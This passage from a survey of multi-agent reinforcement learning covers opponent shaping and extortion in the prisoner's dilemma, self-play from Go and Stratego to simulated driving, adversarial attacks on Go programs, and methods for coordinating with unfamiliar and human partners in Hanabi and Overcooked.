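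Now suppose two such extortioners meet. Each one's gain above 1 would have to be three times the other's, which is possible only if both gains are zero. Each can earn more by cooperating more, because the other's policy rewards cooperation. If both keep learning, they move towards cooperation.

In simulations by Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024, *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*), agents that could observe their partners learning developed extortion policies against naive learners. When two of these agents then trained against each other, they shifted from extortion to cooperation. In a group that contained both kinds of learner from the start, even agents that began by always defecting learned to cooperate. A group without naive learners stayed in mutual defection, because no agent changed quickly enough for the others to discover that they could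 influence it.

This also explains why LOLA agents cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma even though each wrongly models the other as a naive learner. The modeled learner starts from the other player's real policy. If the agent looks only a few learning steps ahead, the modeled policy stays close to the real one, which is itself extortionate, and this pushes the agent to cooperate. Meulemans and colleagues confirmed that LOLA agents with a short look-ahead cooperated. With 20 steps, the modeled policy drifted too far from the real one, and both agents earned little because each kept trying to extort the other.

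### Cooperation without a coded learning rule

All these methods either specify how the other player learns or divide the players into fast and slow learners. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk et al., 2026) tested whether agents could cooperate without either. The agents were recurrent neural networks that based each action on the whole game so far. They played a 100-round prisoner's dilemma. In each round, both players scored 1 if they cooperated and 0 if they defected. If only one defected, the defector scored 2 and the other player lost 1.

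Each agent played half its games against another learning agent and half against opponents with fixed policies. Each fixed opponent had its own randomly drawn policy of five probabilities, like those in Foerster's experiment. The agent had to infer from the moves alone which kind of opponent it faced.

The researchers tried two training methods. One was A2C, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that treats other agents as part of the environment. The other, predictive policy improvement (PPI), trains the network to predict the actions, observations and rewards in a game. To choose an action, a PPI agent uses the network to simulate the next 15 rounds and favours actions that lead to higher rewards. The researchers then retrained the network on the resulting games, and repeated this process for 30 phases.

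Agents trained by either method learned to cooperate with each other, in results averaged over ten random seeds. The researchers then removed parts of the set-up:

- Without the random opponents, agents that trained only against another learner ended in mutual defection.
- Agents that received the opponent's five probabilities at the start, or a signal that it was another learner, also ended in mutual defection.

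Surprisingly, more information about the opponent prevents cooperation. In the researchers' explanation, an agent that has to identify its opponent during the game adapts as it plays, so the other player can influence it. An agent that already knows its opponent doesn't need to adapt, so the other player gains nothing by trying to teach it to cooperate.

They tested this explanation one step at a time with PPI agents:

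1. **Adaptation.** They trained an agent only against random fixed opponents. It learned to identify each one during the game and move towards a best response. Its network weights didn't change while it played, so this fast learning took place entirely in its memory of the game.
2. **Extortion.** They froze this agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned to make the frozen one cooperate on unfair terms.
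3. **Cooperation.** They trained two of the new extortioners against each other. Each pushed the other to cooperate more within a game, and changes to the network weights then reinforced this from one game to the next.

In the mixed pool, every learning agent both adapts quickly within a game, like a naive learner, and updates its weights slowly between games, like the rule in M-FOS. The random opponents keep it adaptable, which also lets the other learner extort it. Early in training, both agents tried to extort each other at the start of a game and cooperated more as it went on.

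The evidence for the last step is weaker with A2C. Pairs of A2C extortioners moved towards cooperation, but in some of the five runs they later fell back into mutual defection. The researchers attribute this to unstable training.

### What the designer still chooses

Weis and colleagues removed the assumed learning rule and the fixed division between fast and slow learners. But they still decided that half the games would be against opponents with five random probabilities, and without those games the agents defected. This assumption is weaker than LOLA's because it doesn't describe how any particular opponent learns, but the outcome depends on it just as much.

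Before the PPI agents started playing, their network also learned from 200,000 games between pairs of the random opponents. When the researchers removed the random opponents from training, they also replaced these games with random moves, so the PPI result doesn't separate the effect of the opponents from the effect of the pretraining. The A2C agents had no pretraining and still cooperated in the mixed pool, which suggests that pretraining isn't essential, although the researchers had to search for suitable training settings in each A2C experiment.

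All the results come from one small game with two players and two actions. The game's fixed length is another limitation, because a player that knows round 100 is the last can gain by defecting in it. If both players reason backwards from there, they defect from the start. Weis and colleagues argue that their small networks behave roughly as if the game had no end, but more capable agents might not. The researchers suggest that large language models could learn to cooperate in a similar way, because they already adapt to what they read, but the study didn't test any.

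Agents also pass through exploitation on the way to cooperation. A partner that adapts but never learns to resist exploitation stays at the second step, like the frozen agent. *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with DUOS, an agent whose learning rule was itself learned through training. While it plays, DUOS sees only its own payoffs and both players' moves. Against a naive learner in the prisoner's dilemma, DUOS ended up cooperating in 16% of rounds, while the learner cooperated in 93%. When two copies of DUOS played each other, they cooperated in 93% of rounds on average, and in almost all of them by the end.

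DUOS's designers also chose its training partners, which were initially 40% copies of itself, 40% naive learners, and 20% players that almost always cooperate or almost always defect. Their comparison with M-FOS indicates how much such choices matter. On a scale where the worst method in their tournament scores 0 and the best scores 1, M-FOS scored 0.005 against a copy of itself in the prisoner's dilemma after training only against naive learners, and 1.03 after training that moved gradually from naive learners to another M-FOS agent.

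Shaping is harder in larger games. In the Coin Game, DUOS learned a rule almost identical to ordinary trial-and-error learning. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) describes another method, Advantage Alignment, as suitable for complicated environments with more than two agents. But Lee and colleagues left it out of their tournament because it failed their reproduction tests.

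## How well do agents learn without a built-in model of others?

Some of the strongest game-playing programs began training with no description of their opponents and learned by playing against copies of themselves. This method, called self-play, works best in two-player zero-sum games, where an agent can play well without knowing who its opponent is.

### Why two-player zero-sum games suit self-play

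John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every finite game of this kind has a value, v. If x and y are the two players' policies and V(x, y) is the first player's average payoff, then

max_x min_y V(x, y) = min_y max_x V(x, y) = v

The first player has a policy that earns at least v on average whatever the opponent does, and the opponent has a policy that limits the first player to an average of at most v. Together these policies form a Nash equilibrium. In rock-paper-scissors, v is 0.

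A learner that finds such a policy is safe against unfamiliar opponents without modelling them or sharing a convention with them. Suppose two separate training runs arrive at different equilibria, (x₁, y₁) and (x₂, y₂), and x₁ plays against y₂. Since x₁ earns at least v and y₂ concedes at most v, the result is exactly v, and neither player can gain by switching policies. Separately trained agents lack this protection in the corridor, where they may have learned opposite conventions.

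Copies of a policy also make good practice opponents. A copy that finds a weakness in the policy wins by exploiting it, and further training can correct the weakness. The opponents improve as the policy does, which *TerraZero* (2026), a paper on simulated driving, describes as an automatic curriculum.

This process can fail under other payoffs. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) analyses a game in which a challenger sets programming tasks for a solver. The challenger earns the most from tasks that the solver completes only occasionally. A capable enough challenger can produce that success rate with tasks that teach the solver nothing useful, which stops progress. The guarantee of v also disappears with three or more players, because the others' choices can together leave a player with less than its equilibrium payoff.

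### From Go to Stratego

DeepMind's AlphaGo still relied on human games, learning to predict experts' moves from about 30 million positions before improving by self-play. In March 2016, it beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, 4–1.

AlphaGo Zero (2017) used no human games. Its neural network began by playing at random. A tree search examined possible continuations, using the network's output to find better moves. The network then learned to predict those moves and the winner of each game. After three days and 4.9 million games, the program beat the version that had defeated Lee Sedol by 100 games to none. AlphaZero (2018) extended the method to chess and shogi. After nine hours of training on thousands of specialised chips, it played 1,000 games against Stockfish, a leading chess program, and won 155, lost 6 and drew the rest.

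Stratego, unlike Go and chess, hides information from the players. Each player secretly arranges 40 pieces in one of over 10³³ possible ways, compared with 1,326 possible hands in Texas hold'em. Successful poker programs used methods that need more computation as the amount of hidden information grows, which made them impractical for Stratego. DeepNash, presented in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022), learned by self-play and won the vast majority of its games against existing programs it had never trained against, but lost a few. Even exact equilibrium play might have lost some of those games, because it guarantees only an average result and an opponent's reckless attack occasionally succeeds.

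The best human Stratego players remained ahead until Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) introduced Ataraxos in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*. In games with hidden information, simple self-play can cycle through strategies, as two learners can in rock-paper-scissors. The researchers damped these cycles with a penalty for departing from random play and limits on how much each update could change the policy. Random play is very weak in Stratego, so they began with a strong penalty and large updates, and reduced both during training. When they reduced the penalty too quickly, the policy lost its variety, stopped improving and was often easy to exploit.

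Ataraxos has no model of any particular opponent, but it has to infer the opponent's hidden pieces, using a second network trained on its own games. Before each move, the program samples possible arrangements from this network, plays out candidate moves with its own policy on both sides, and shifts its policy towards the moves that did best. It therefore assumes that its opponent arranges and moves pieces as it would itself. When the researchers replaced the learned starting arrangements with random ones, they got a weaker player, partly because training had left it with inaccurate predictions of its opponents' pieces.

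The program played 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion, winning 15, losing 1 and drawing 4. Niemeijer knew that it would not adapt to him, and he had three weeks to look for weaknesses. Training took 163 million games and cost a few thousand dollars. DeepNash had needed about 30 times as many games and 500 times the computing cost.

Self-play has since succeeded in a faster game too. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes an agent for a real-time strategy game with hidden information. The agent trained for seven days on four graphics processors, with rewards based only on winning or losing. It ranked first in all ten weekly standings during two months on the public ladder and beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18.

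Programs that don't imitate people can also find strategies that people have overlooked. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) gives the example of Libratus, which beat champion poker players in 2017 with unusually large bets that were not part of top-level play at the time.

### Driving without human data

Self-play has produced capable simulated drivers, although it doesn't guarantee safety around drivers the agents didn't train with, because driving isn't zero-sum (both drivers lose in a crash). In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) built a simulator called Gigaflow that runs 38,400 worlds at once, each with up to 150 road users. One neural network controls all the road users. In under ten days on a machine with eight graphics processors, the agents drove 1.6 billion kilometres, or about 9,500 years of driving, and learned without any human driving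 data.

The researchers then tested the policy on three established benchmarks without further training. The table shows its results next to those of the best earlier system in each of their comparisons.

| Benchmark | Measure | Self-play policy | Best earlier system |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA (Longest6 routes) | Score out of 100 | 92 | 83 |
| nuPlan | Score out of 100 | 93.8 | 92.2 |
| Waymax | Scenarios with a collision | 0.43% | 4.59% |

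These are strong results for a policy that was never trained on the benchmarks' data, but they don't show that it can negotiate with people. The scenarios in nuPlan and Waymax start from recorded traffic, then a formula controls the other cars, setting their speed mainly by the gap to whatever is ahead. CARLA's cars follow hand-written rules.

In a separate test, the policy drove an average of three million kilometres between incidents. For comparison, the researchers cite a US average of one police-reported crash per 829,000 kilometres. But the other road users in this test were copies of the policy set to drive cautiously, so the figure mostly measures how well the policy drives among copies of itself. On a measure of how closely simulated traffic resembles real recordings, the policy scored 0.62, compared with 0.72 for the recordings themselves and 0.50 for a simulation in which nobody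 moved.

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues wrote no model of how other drivers behave, but they made many choices about what the agents would experience:

- **Rewards.** The reward has nine terms, including reaching a goal, avoiding collisions, staying on the road, driving smoothly and stopping at red lights.
- **Driving styles.** Most of the terms have random weights for each agent. Some agents therefore drive cautiously, others tend to run red lights, and a few will drive against the traffic. An agent knows its own weights but nobody else's.
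- **Mistakes.** Up to 5% of agents occasionally fail to see other vehicles, and up to 10% brake sharply for no reason.
- **Traffic lights.** No red light lasts longer than ten seconds, because an agent that values early rewards more might learn to run a long one.

The designers chose a population of training partners who don't always cooperate, because they wanted a driver that doesn't depend on others' cooperation. The variety is limited, however. As *SHRED* (2026) points out, all of Gigaflow's road users obey the same equations of motion and choose destinations in the same way, so a pedestrian is in effect a very small vehicle.

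Later attempts have had mixed results. The policies in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026), which builds on ideas from Gigaflow, performed worse than Gigaflow's. They exploited a loophole in the reward at stop lines, ignored stop signs and relied too heavily on other cars to cooperate. *DriveZero* (2026) compared training a single car in simulated traffic with self-play, in which the same policy also drove up to ten of the other cars. Self-play had no consistent advantage, even with twice as many training updates. People may be even harder to coordinate with than other cars in simulation. *SPACeR* (2025) notes that self-play policies can diverge from human behaviour and fail to coordinate with it safely.

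### The bitter lesson and its critics

Rich Sutton, one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning, argued in his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson" that AI researchers have repeatedly built their own understanding of a problem into their programs, which helped at first. In his account, progress then leveled off, and search and learning, general methods that can use more computation, overtook these programs. His examples were chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

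Sutton's argument depends on computation becoming cheaper. If the amount of computation is fixed, built-in knowledge may be the only way to improve a program, but far more computation becomes available over a somewhat longer period. Sutton also thought that the world is too complicated for designers to describe by hand. He recommended that they stop building in simple ways of thinking about, among other things, "multiple agents", and build in only the methods that can discover such patterns.

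Recent self-play systems give him some support. Ataraxos, the Generals.io agent and the Gigaflow driver save computation by training mainly on decisions that turned out noticeably better or worse than expected. This roughly halved the computation per training step for Generals.io, cut the time per step by a factor of 2.5 in Stratego, and more than doubled the speed of training in Gigaflow. The technique uses no knowledge of board games, traffic or other agents.

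The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within days, in "A Better Lesson", that the human contribution had only moved to the design of the learning system. Networks that recognise images work well partly because people designed them to recognise an object wherever it appears in the picture. He also objected to the amount of data and energy such systems use, and doubted that computation would keep getting cheaper at the same rate.

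The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus had made a related argument in 2018, in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*. AlphaGo Zero's designers described it as starting from a blank slate, but they had given it the rules of Go, a tree search and a network suited to patterns on a grid. They had also built in the fact that rotating or reflecting the board doesn't change who is winning. AlphaZero later dropped this symmetry and still became stronger, which supports Sutton's argument, but it kept the search and the rules.

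The disagreement is partly about what counts as built-in knowledge. AlphaZero contains no description of any opponent's style, but its search models the opponent as choosing moves much as AlphaZero would. This is sensible in a two-player zero-sum game, but it works poorly when two agents are trying to pass each other in a corridor. Sutton's argument also works best where experience is easy to generate. Sokota and colleagues limit their own practical claims to problems with fast, accurate simulators, and nobody can simulate an unfamiliar person that accurately.

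### How adversaries beat superhuman Go programs

The guarantee for zero-sum games requires an exact equilibrium, which self-play in a large game only approximates. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, by Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues (2023), showed how far the approximation can fall short. The researchers trained an adversary against a fixed copy of KataGo, an open-source program that learned by self-play in much the same way as AlphaZero. The adversary could consult KataGo's network to predict the replies to its moves, and it won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings.

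The adversary won by luring KataGo into forming a ring of stones around a small group and then surrounding the ring, not by playing Go well. KataGo treated the ring as safe until it was too late to save. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur player and one of the researchers, learned the method and, without a computer's help, won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based program. The attack also worked against other superhuman Go programs that the adversary had not trained against.

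A likely reason is that copies of KataGo rarely created such positions for each other. Self-play corrects the weaknesses that a copy finds, and a copy tends to miss the same ones as the original. The adversary had an exact model of its one opponent, which is the strongest built-in assumption possible, and this let it beat KataGo even though it played Go poorly.

Tom Tseng and colleagues tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), and trained new adversaries against each.

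| Defence | Win rate of the new adversary |
|---|---|
| Training KataGo on hand-made examples of the attack | 91% |
| Repeatedly training KataGo against new adversaries | 81% |
| Replacing its network with a different kind (a vision transformer) | 78% |

Some of the defences stopped the known attacks, but none withstood a newly trained adversary. Most of the successful new attacks were variations on the same ring. Playing twenty games against a champion is a much weaker test than training an adversary, so the result against Niemeijer is weak evidence of how exploitable Ataraxos is.

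### When agents learn to model their partners

An agent trained by trial and error may develop a model of others on its own if it has a memory. In *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025) looked for such models in agents playing Overcooked, a cooperative game in which two agents prepare and serve soup. Their agent was a recurrent neural network, which has a memory, and it was trained only to deliver more soup.

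Each partner had one speed for preparing ingredients and another for serving, and the agent could not see either speed. At every step, the agent could choose which job its partner did. In tests with combinations of speeds it had not seen in training, the agent delivered more soup than either a network without memory or one trained with a single partner. It also tended to give each partner the job that partner did faster.

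To find out what the agent had stored, the researchers trained simple classifiers to read the partner's speeds from its memory. At the start of a game, these did no better than chance. Their accuracy rose as the agent watched its partner work, and how far it rose depended on the training:

- It rose the most when the agent had trained with varied partners and could assign their jobs.
- It rose less when the agent had trained with only one partner.
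- It rose the least when the agent had trained with varied partners but could not assign their jobs.

Training with varied partners was therefore not enough on its own for the agent to learn what each partner was good at. An agent that can't influence what its partner does has less use for that information, so training is less likely to preserve it. The agent could also revise its estimate of a partner's skills. When the researchers replaced a partner that was quicker at preparing ingredients with one that was quicker at serving, soup production fell, then recovered as the agent assigned the new partner mostly to serving.

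In another experiment, the agent could see only its own square and what it was holding. Its partners differed in how often they acted at random. The agent averaged 9.43 soups per game, compared with 5.8 for one that had trained with a single partner and 1.08 for one without memory. These scores show that the agent adapted to partners it couldn't see, but they aren't enough to show that it stored a model of those partners.

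The models that emerged were also simple. They covered two speeds in one game, with partners that always did the job they were given, and did not cover what a partner wanted or believed. The designers had supplied both conditions that mattered, varied partners and the power to direct them.

### Does a goal predictor help a trial-and-error learner?

*When Does Opponent Modeling Pay Off?* (Petran and Edelkamp, 2027) compared an ordinary trial-and-error learner with one that also had a model of its opponent. In the test game, two players race to collect food on an 11-by-11 grid. Fog limits their view to two squares in one version and five in the other. Both learners used deep Q-learning, which replaces Q-learning's table with a neural network. The learner with the opponent model also received a map of where its opponent was probably heading, which a separate module produced from up to 50 past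 observations.

The module learned from completed games, using the food the opponent eventually reached as the correct answer for each step leading up to it. When the researchers trained the module from scratch alongside the learner, its early maps were no better than noise, and the learner came to ignore them permanently. They therefore trained the module first on games between two kinds of hand-written agent, a greedy one that goes for the nearest food and a simple one that picks food at random. The learners trained only against the greedy agent.

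The module's clearest benefit was more reliable training. With the standard one-step update, some of the plain learner's runs failed or degraded badly in three of the four combinations of map and fog, while the learner with the module never collapsed. The next table shows how much more food per game the learner collected with the module on the map with scattered food, where an even split is 3.5 items each. The tracker is an opponent that sees everything and tries to take the food nearest the learner. In the three-step version, each update uses the rewards from three steps, which makes training more stable.

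| Opponent | Fog | Gain with one-step updates | Gain with three-step updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | Thick | 0.71 | 0.64 |
| Greedy | Thin | 1.50 | 0.41 |
| Simple | Thick | 0.66 | 0.31 |
| Simple | Thin | 1.16 | 0.52 |
| Tracker | Thick | 0.52 | 0.12 |
| Tracker | Thin | 1.13 | 0.02 |

The gain against the tracker disappeared only where the plain learner had trained well. Petran and Edelkamp explain that an agent looking for food has a goal somewhere on the map, and its path reveals information that the learner lacks. The tracker's goal is the learner itself, which already knows its own position. With one-step updates, the remaining gain came from more stable training.

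To test whether the learner used its predictions of the opponent as it played, the researchers blanked out the opponent map after training. With three-step updates, the advantage disappeared in five of the six cases, so the learner had been using the predictions. With one-step updates, some advantage remained against every opponent. The test is imperfect because the learner had never seen a blank map before.

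The gain against the simple agent is limited evidence that the learner can adapt to unfamiliar agents. The learner had never encountered that agent, but the module's training data included its behaviour. Each figure also comes from at most three training runs, and the gain of 0.31 had an equally large standard deviation.

It is also uncertain whether predicting goals made training stable. The module gave its learner a summary of 50 past observations, which the plain learner lacked, and any useful memory might have helped. When the researchers gave both learners a map of estimated food and opponent positions, the module's advantage, averaged across the two kinds of update, fell from 0.96 to 0.04 items in thin fog, but only from 0.90 to 0.60 in thick fog.

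## Why do self-trained agents fail with unfamiliar partners, and which assumptions help?

The guarantee for self-trained agents in two-player zero-sum games doesn't extend to cooperation, so an agent that plays perfectly with a copy of itself may still fail with an unfamiliar partner.

### Ten levers and an arbitrary choice

In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) reduce the problem to a small game in which two strangers each choose one of ten levers without communicating. They earn 1 point if they choose the same lever from among the first nine, 0.9 if they both choose the tenth, and nothing if they choose different levers.

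Agents trained by self-play learn to choose one of the nine levers worth 1 instead of the tenth, worth 0.9, because two copies of an agent can always match. Which of the nine they choose depends on chance events during training, so the choice is an arbitrary convention. Two agents from separate training runs match one time in nine and earn about 0.11 on average. They could have earned 0.9 by both choosing the tenth lever, but more self-play won't lead them there, because it always favors the other nine.

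Researchers test for such conventions with cross-play, which pairs agents from separate training runs. An agent that scores well with its training partner but badly in cross-play has learned conventions that only that partner follows.

### Telling the agent what is interchangeable

Other-Play, the method that Hu and colleagues propose, requires the designer to list the game's symmetries. A symmetry is a way of relabelling situations and actions that leaves the rules and rewards unchanged, such as swapping two of the nine levers. The agent then looks for the policy

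π* = argmax_π E_φ [ J(π₁, φ(π₂)) ]

π₁ and π₂ are the two players' parts of the policy, and J is their average total reward. E_φ is the average over the listed symmetries φ, and φ(π₂) is the partner's part after relabelling. Ordinary self-play maximises J(π₁, π₂), without relabelling.

In the lever game, the symmetries are all the ways of shuffling the nine equal levers. Choosing one of the nine earns an average reward of 1/9, because the shuffle moves the partner's choice to each of them equally often. Choosing the tenth lever earns 0.9, because no shuffle affects it. Two designers who use Other-Play independently therefore arrive at the same lever. Hu and colleagues prove that if designers can't agree on labels in advance, no other training method would do better for a pair of them.

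Hu and colleagues used random relabelling in a larger game, Hanabi. In this cooperative card game, players see one another's cards but not their own. They give hints about colour or number and try to build a stack of five cards in each of five colours, for a maximum of 25 points. Because the colours are interchangeable, the training program gave each player its own random relabelling of them at the start of every game.

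The researchers began with SAD, the leading reinforcement learning method for Hanabi at the time. In some versions, they also trained the agent to predict whether a card was playable. They trained 12 agents with each method, using four network designs.

| Training method | Score with own partner | Score in cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| SAD with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| SAD with card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 |
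| SAD with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The scores in the first column are almost identical, so a researcher who tested agents only with their own partners would not have noticed the problem. One SAD agent hinted a certain colour to tell its partner to discard the first card, but an agent from another run took the same hint as an instruction to play the second card. Card prediction on its own helped slightly more than Other-Play, although it contains no assumption about partners. Hu and colleagues explain that it encourages agents to act on what they know about the cards.

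Twenty members of a board game club, who knew Hanabi but were not experts, then played one game with the best Other-Play agent and one with a leading self-play agent. They averaged 15.75 points with the first and 9.15 with the second. The self-play agent had scored 20.99 in cross-play with agents that differed from it only in their random starting point. So an agent can do well in cross-play with similar agents and still be a poor partner for people.

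### What a symmetry leaves out

A list of symmetries is a hard assumption, because the shuffling removes any evidence that the labels matter. Suppose one of the nine levers pays 2, but the designer declared all nine interchangeable. During training, choosing one of the nine would earn about 0.12 on average, so the agents choose the tenth lever and collect 0.9 instead of 2.

A true symmetry can also lower the agent's score if people don't treat the labels as equal. Suppose somebody paints one of the nine levers red, and 60% of people choose it while the rest choose the tenth. An agent would earn 0.6 on average by choosing red, but an Other-Play agent ignores the paint, chooses the tenth lever, and earns 0.36. In the corridor, it would likewise ignore the building's custom of keeping left.

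Other-Play can also leave several equally good but incompatible policies. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) gives an example with two levers and two rounds, in which the players lose a point whenever they fail to match. After a lucky match in the first round, both can repeat their choice or both can switch. Both plans treat the levers alike, so Other-Play allows either, but an agent that repeats will fail with one that switches. Similarly, in Hanabi, one agent used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card", a convention that shuffling the colours doesn't disturb.

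The designer also has to find the symmetries, which is computationally hard according to *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (Cui, Hu and colleagues, 2022). Cui and colleagues instead assume levels of reasoning, close to those in Vidal and Durfee's market, and train each agent to best respond to an agent one level below it. Hu and colleagues had tried this and found that it failed in cross-play. The same assumption worked better when Cui and colleagues trained all the levels at the same time. Their agents got results competitive with other methods, including when paired with a program that plays like a person.

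A learner can also find the symmetries itself. *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) looks for transformations of a policy that preserve its average score, including some that don't simply rename things. In Hanabi, the learned transformations came close to this, lowering the Other-Play scores of trained policies only from 23.59 to 23.34.

### Learning how people cook

A designer can give the agent a model of the conventions people use instead of excluding arbitrary conventions. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, tested this in a simplified version of Overcooked, the cooperative soup-making game. They built five kitchens. Some were so cramped that players kept getting in each other's way, and others required players to divide the work.

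They recorded 12 to 17 games played by pairs of people in each kitchen. They trained a neural network on half of the recordings to copy what people did, and used it as the agent's practice partner. They trained a second network on the other half to simulate a person in the tests. For comparison, they also trained agents by self-play and in a population of agents that played with one another.

The self-play and population-trained agents did very well with their own partners and far worse with the simulated person. The agent trained with the human model did much better than either. Sixty real people then each played in all five kitchens with one kind of agent. The agent trained with the human model outscored both others in three kitchens and did about as well as the better of them in the other two.

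The self-play agents' failures resembled those in the lever game. In a kitchen with two pots, they used only the top one, and waited for it while the person filled the other. In the Coordination Ring, where the players walk around a central counter, they acted as if everyone would go in one direction and kept colliding with people who went the other way.

The human model gave a smaller advantage with real people than in simulation. Carroll and colleagues suggest that people worked out the self-play agents' habits and adjusted to them, which the simulated person couldn't do. The agent with the human model couldn't benefit from such adjustments because its practice partner never made any.

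A poor human model helped less and could do harm. In two of the kitchens, the network copied people badly, and the agent that relied on it did less well. A planning program that calculated its best response to the human model performed well when it had the exact model of its partner, but it got stuck in loops when it had the slightly different model from the other half of the recordings.

### Many partners and no human data

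Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, argued that an agent mostly needs variety in its practice partners. Their method, fictitious co-play, has two stages:

1. The researchers train 32 agents separately by self-play, so that they arrive at different conventions. They save each agent at the start of training, when it has reached half its final score, and at the end.
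2. They train a new agent to cooperate with all 96 saved versions, which no longer learn. The new agent has to adapt to its partners because they won't adapt to it.

In the same kind of kitchens, 114 people each played 20 one-minute games with a range of agents. Teams with the fictitious co-play agent delivered more soup than teams with agents trained by self-play, in a population, or with a human model. People also preferred the fictitious co-play agent to all the others.

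Practising with less skilled partners greatly improved the results. With a simulated person, the full method delivered 10.6 soups a game, while a version that had practised only with fully trained partners delivered 4.7. With a partner that acted at random, the figures were 8.6 and 1.0.

This doesn't show that variety always helps more than human data. The human model in this comparison was trained on about a third as much recorded play per kitchen as Carroll's model, and it imitated a single average player. Strouse and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches.

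The methods so far differ mainly in what the designer supplies:

| Method | What the designer supplies | What the agent may still lack |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | Copies of the agent | Any convention but its own |
| Other-Play | A list of interchangeable labels | Conventions that people attach to labels |
| Human model (Carroll and colleagues) | Recorded games between people | Partners who adapt, and behaviour missing from the recordings |
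| Fictitious co-play | Partners with different conventions and skills | Conventions that self-play never produces |

People don't share a single convention either. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) found several among 25 people who played in the Coordination Ring. The most successful of the four agents tested had trained to handle a range of conventions, and only its teams outscored people playing with an expert human partner.

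### Conventions or unfamiliar situations?

Practising with a copied human might help simply because the copy makes more mistakes than a self-play agent and so exposes the learning agent to more situations, whether or not the copy resembles a person. Carroll and colleagues mentioned this as another possible explanation for their results, but thought it unlikely. Six years later, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025), in *OvercookedV2*, found that exposure to too few situations accounts for much of self-trained agents' failure with unfamiliar partners.

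A guessing game illustrates the difference. Alice sees either a cat or a dog and presses one of several buttons. Whichever button she presses, an even-numbered bulb lights up for one animal and an odd-numbered bulb for the other, and Bob has to name the animal. He needs no convention, because he can always tell the animal from whether the bulb's number is odd or even. But separately trained pairs fail in cross-play, because each Bob has learned only the bulbs that his own Alice lights. A Bob who trained with an Alice who pressed buttons at random scored perfectly with every partner.

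The researchers then trained ten agents for each of the original kitchens. In the second version of the training, games started from situations that arise when agents from different runs play together. Each agent still practised only with copies of itself, so it could not learn another agent's conventions.

| Kitchen | Ordinary: own partner | Ordinary: cross-play | Varied starts: own partner | Varied starts: cross-play |
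|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 259 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 277 | 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

In two kitchens, agents had no trouble playing with strangers to begin with. In Forced Coordination, varied starting states almost closed the gap between playing with a copy and playing with a stranger. In the Coordination Ring, they doubled cross-play scores but only narrowed the gap from 118 points to 71. Players in that kitchen have to agree on a direction, so arbitrary conventions probably still matter there. These results may also explain why unskilled partners helped so much in fictitious co-play, since they too put the agent in situations that a good partner would avoid.

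*Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (2025) extends this idea from varied situations to varied environments, as Carroll and colleagues had suggested. Agents that trained by self-play across many environments could cooperate with new partners, including people, in environments they had never seen. A habit such as always using the top pot helps little in a kitchen with a different layout. The paper presents this result as a challenge to the view that self-play is insufficient for cooperation. The designer still makes an important choice about the range of tasks, but not about the behaviour of other agents.

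Varied experience isn't enough if one player has to tell the other something. Gessler and colleagues designed new kitchens in which only one player can see which soup to make. In one kind, that player can give up some reward to press a button that shows the recipe to both. In another, the players learn only after a delivery whether the soup was right, so they have to work out a code as they play. In the third, the informed player can demonstrate the recipe by putting the first ingredients in the pot. The next table gives cross-play scores for the simpler kitchen of each kind.

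| How the players can share the recipe | Self-play | Self-play with varied starts | Other-Play | Fictitious co-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paying to show it | −55 | −17 | 4 | 46 |
| Feedback after delivery | −81 | −55 | −3 | 6 |
| Demonstration | 36 | 112 | 47 | 1 |

Self-play agents scored between 145 and 172 in these kitchens with their own partners, and every method scored well below that in cross-play. The self-play agents had learned signals, such as placing a particular ingredient on a counter, that unfamiliar partners misread. The symmetries of Overcooked depend on the kitchen, so Other-Play also needed a new list of symmetries for each one. Scores varied a great deal between pairs, and the comparison is a little unfair to fictitious co-play because it trains an agent to follow a partner's lead, but here the agent's partner was also a follower. The agents also trained with a relatively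 small set of partners.

### Staying close to human play in Diplomacy

Diplomacy is a much larger test of conventions. Seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe, and in the "no-press" version they can't send messages. All players reveal their orders at the same time. A unit can support another player's attack only if its order exactly matches the attack, so two players who want to help each other have to guess the same plan.

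In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained a program called DORA by self-play, without any human games. In a two-player version of Diplomacy, it scored 87% over 26 games against top human players, or 78% after a correction for luck. That version has no allies, so the players don't need a shared convention.

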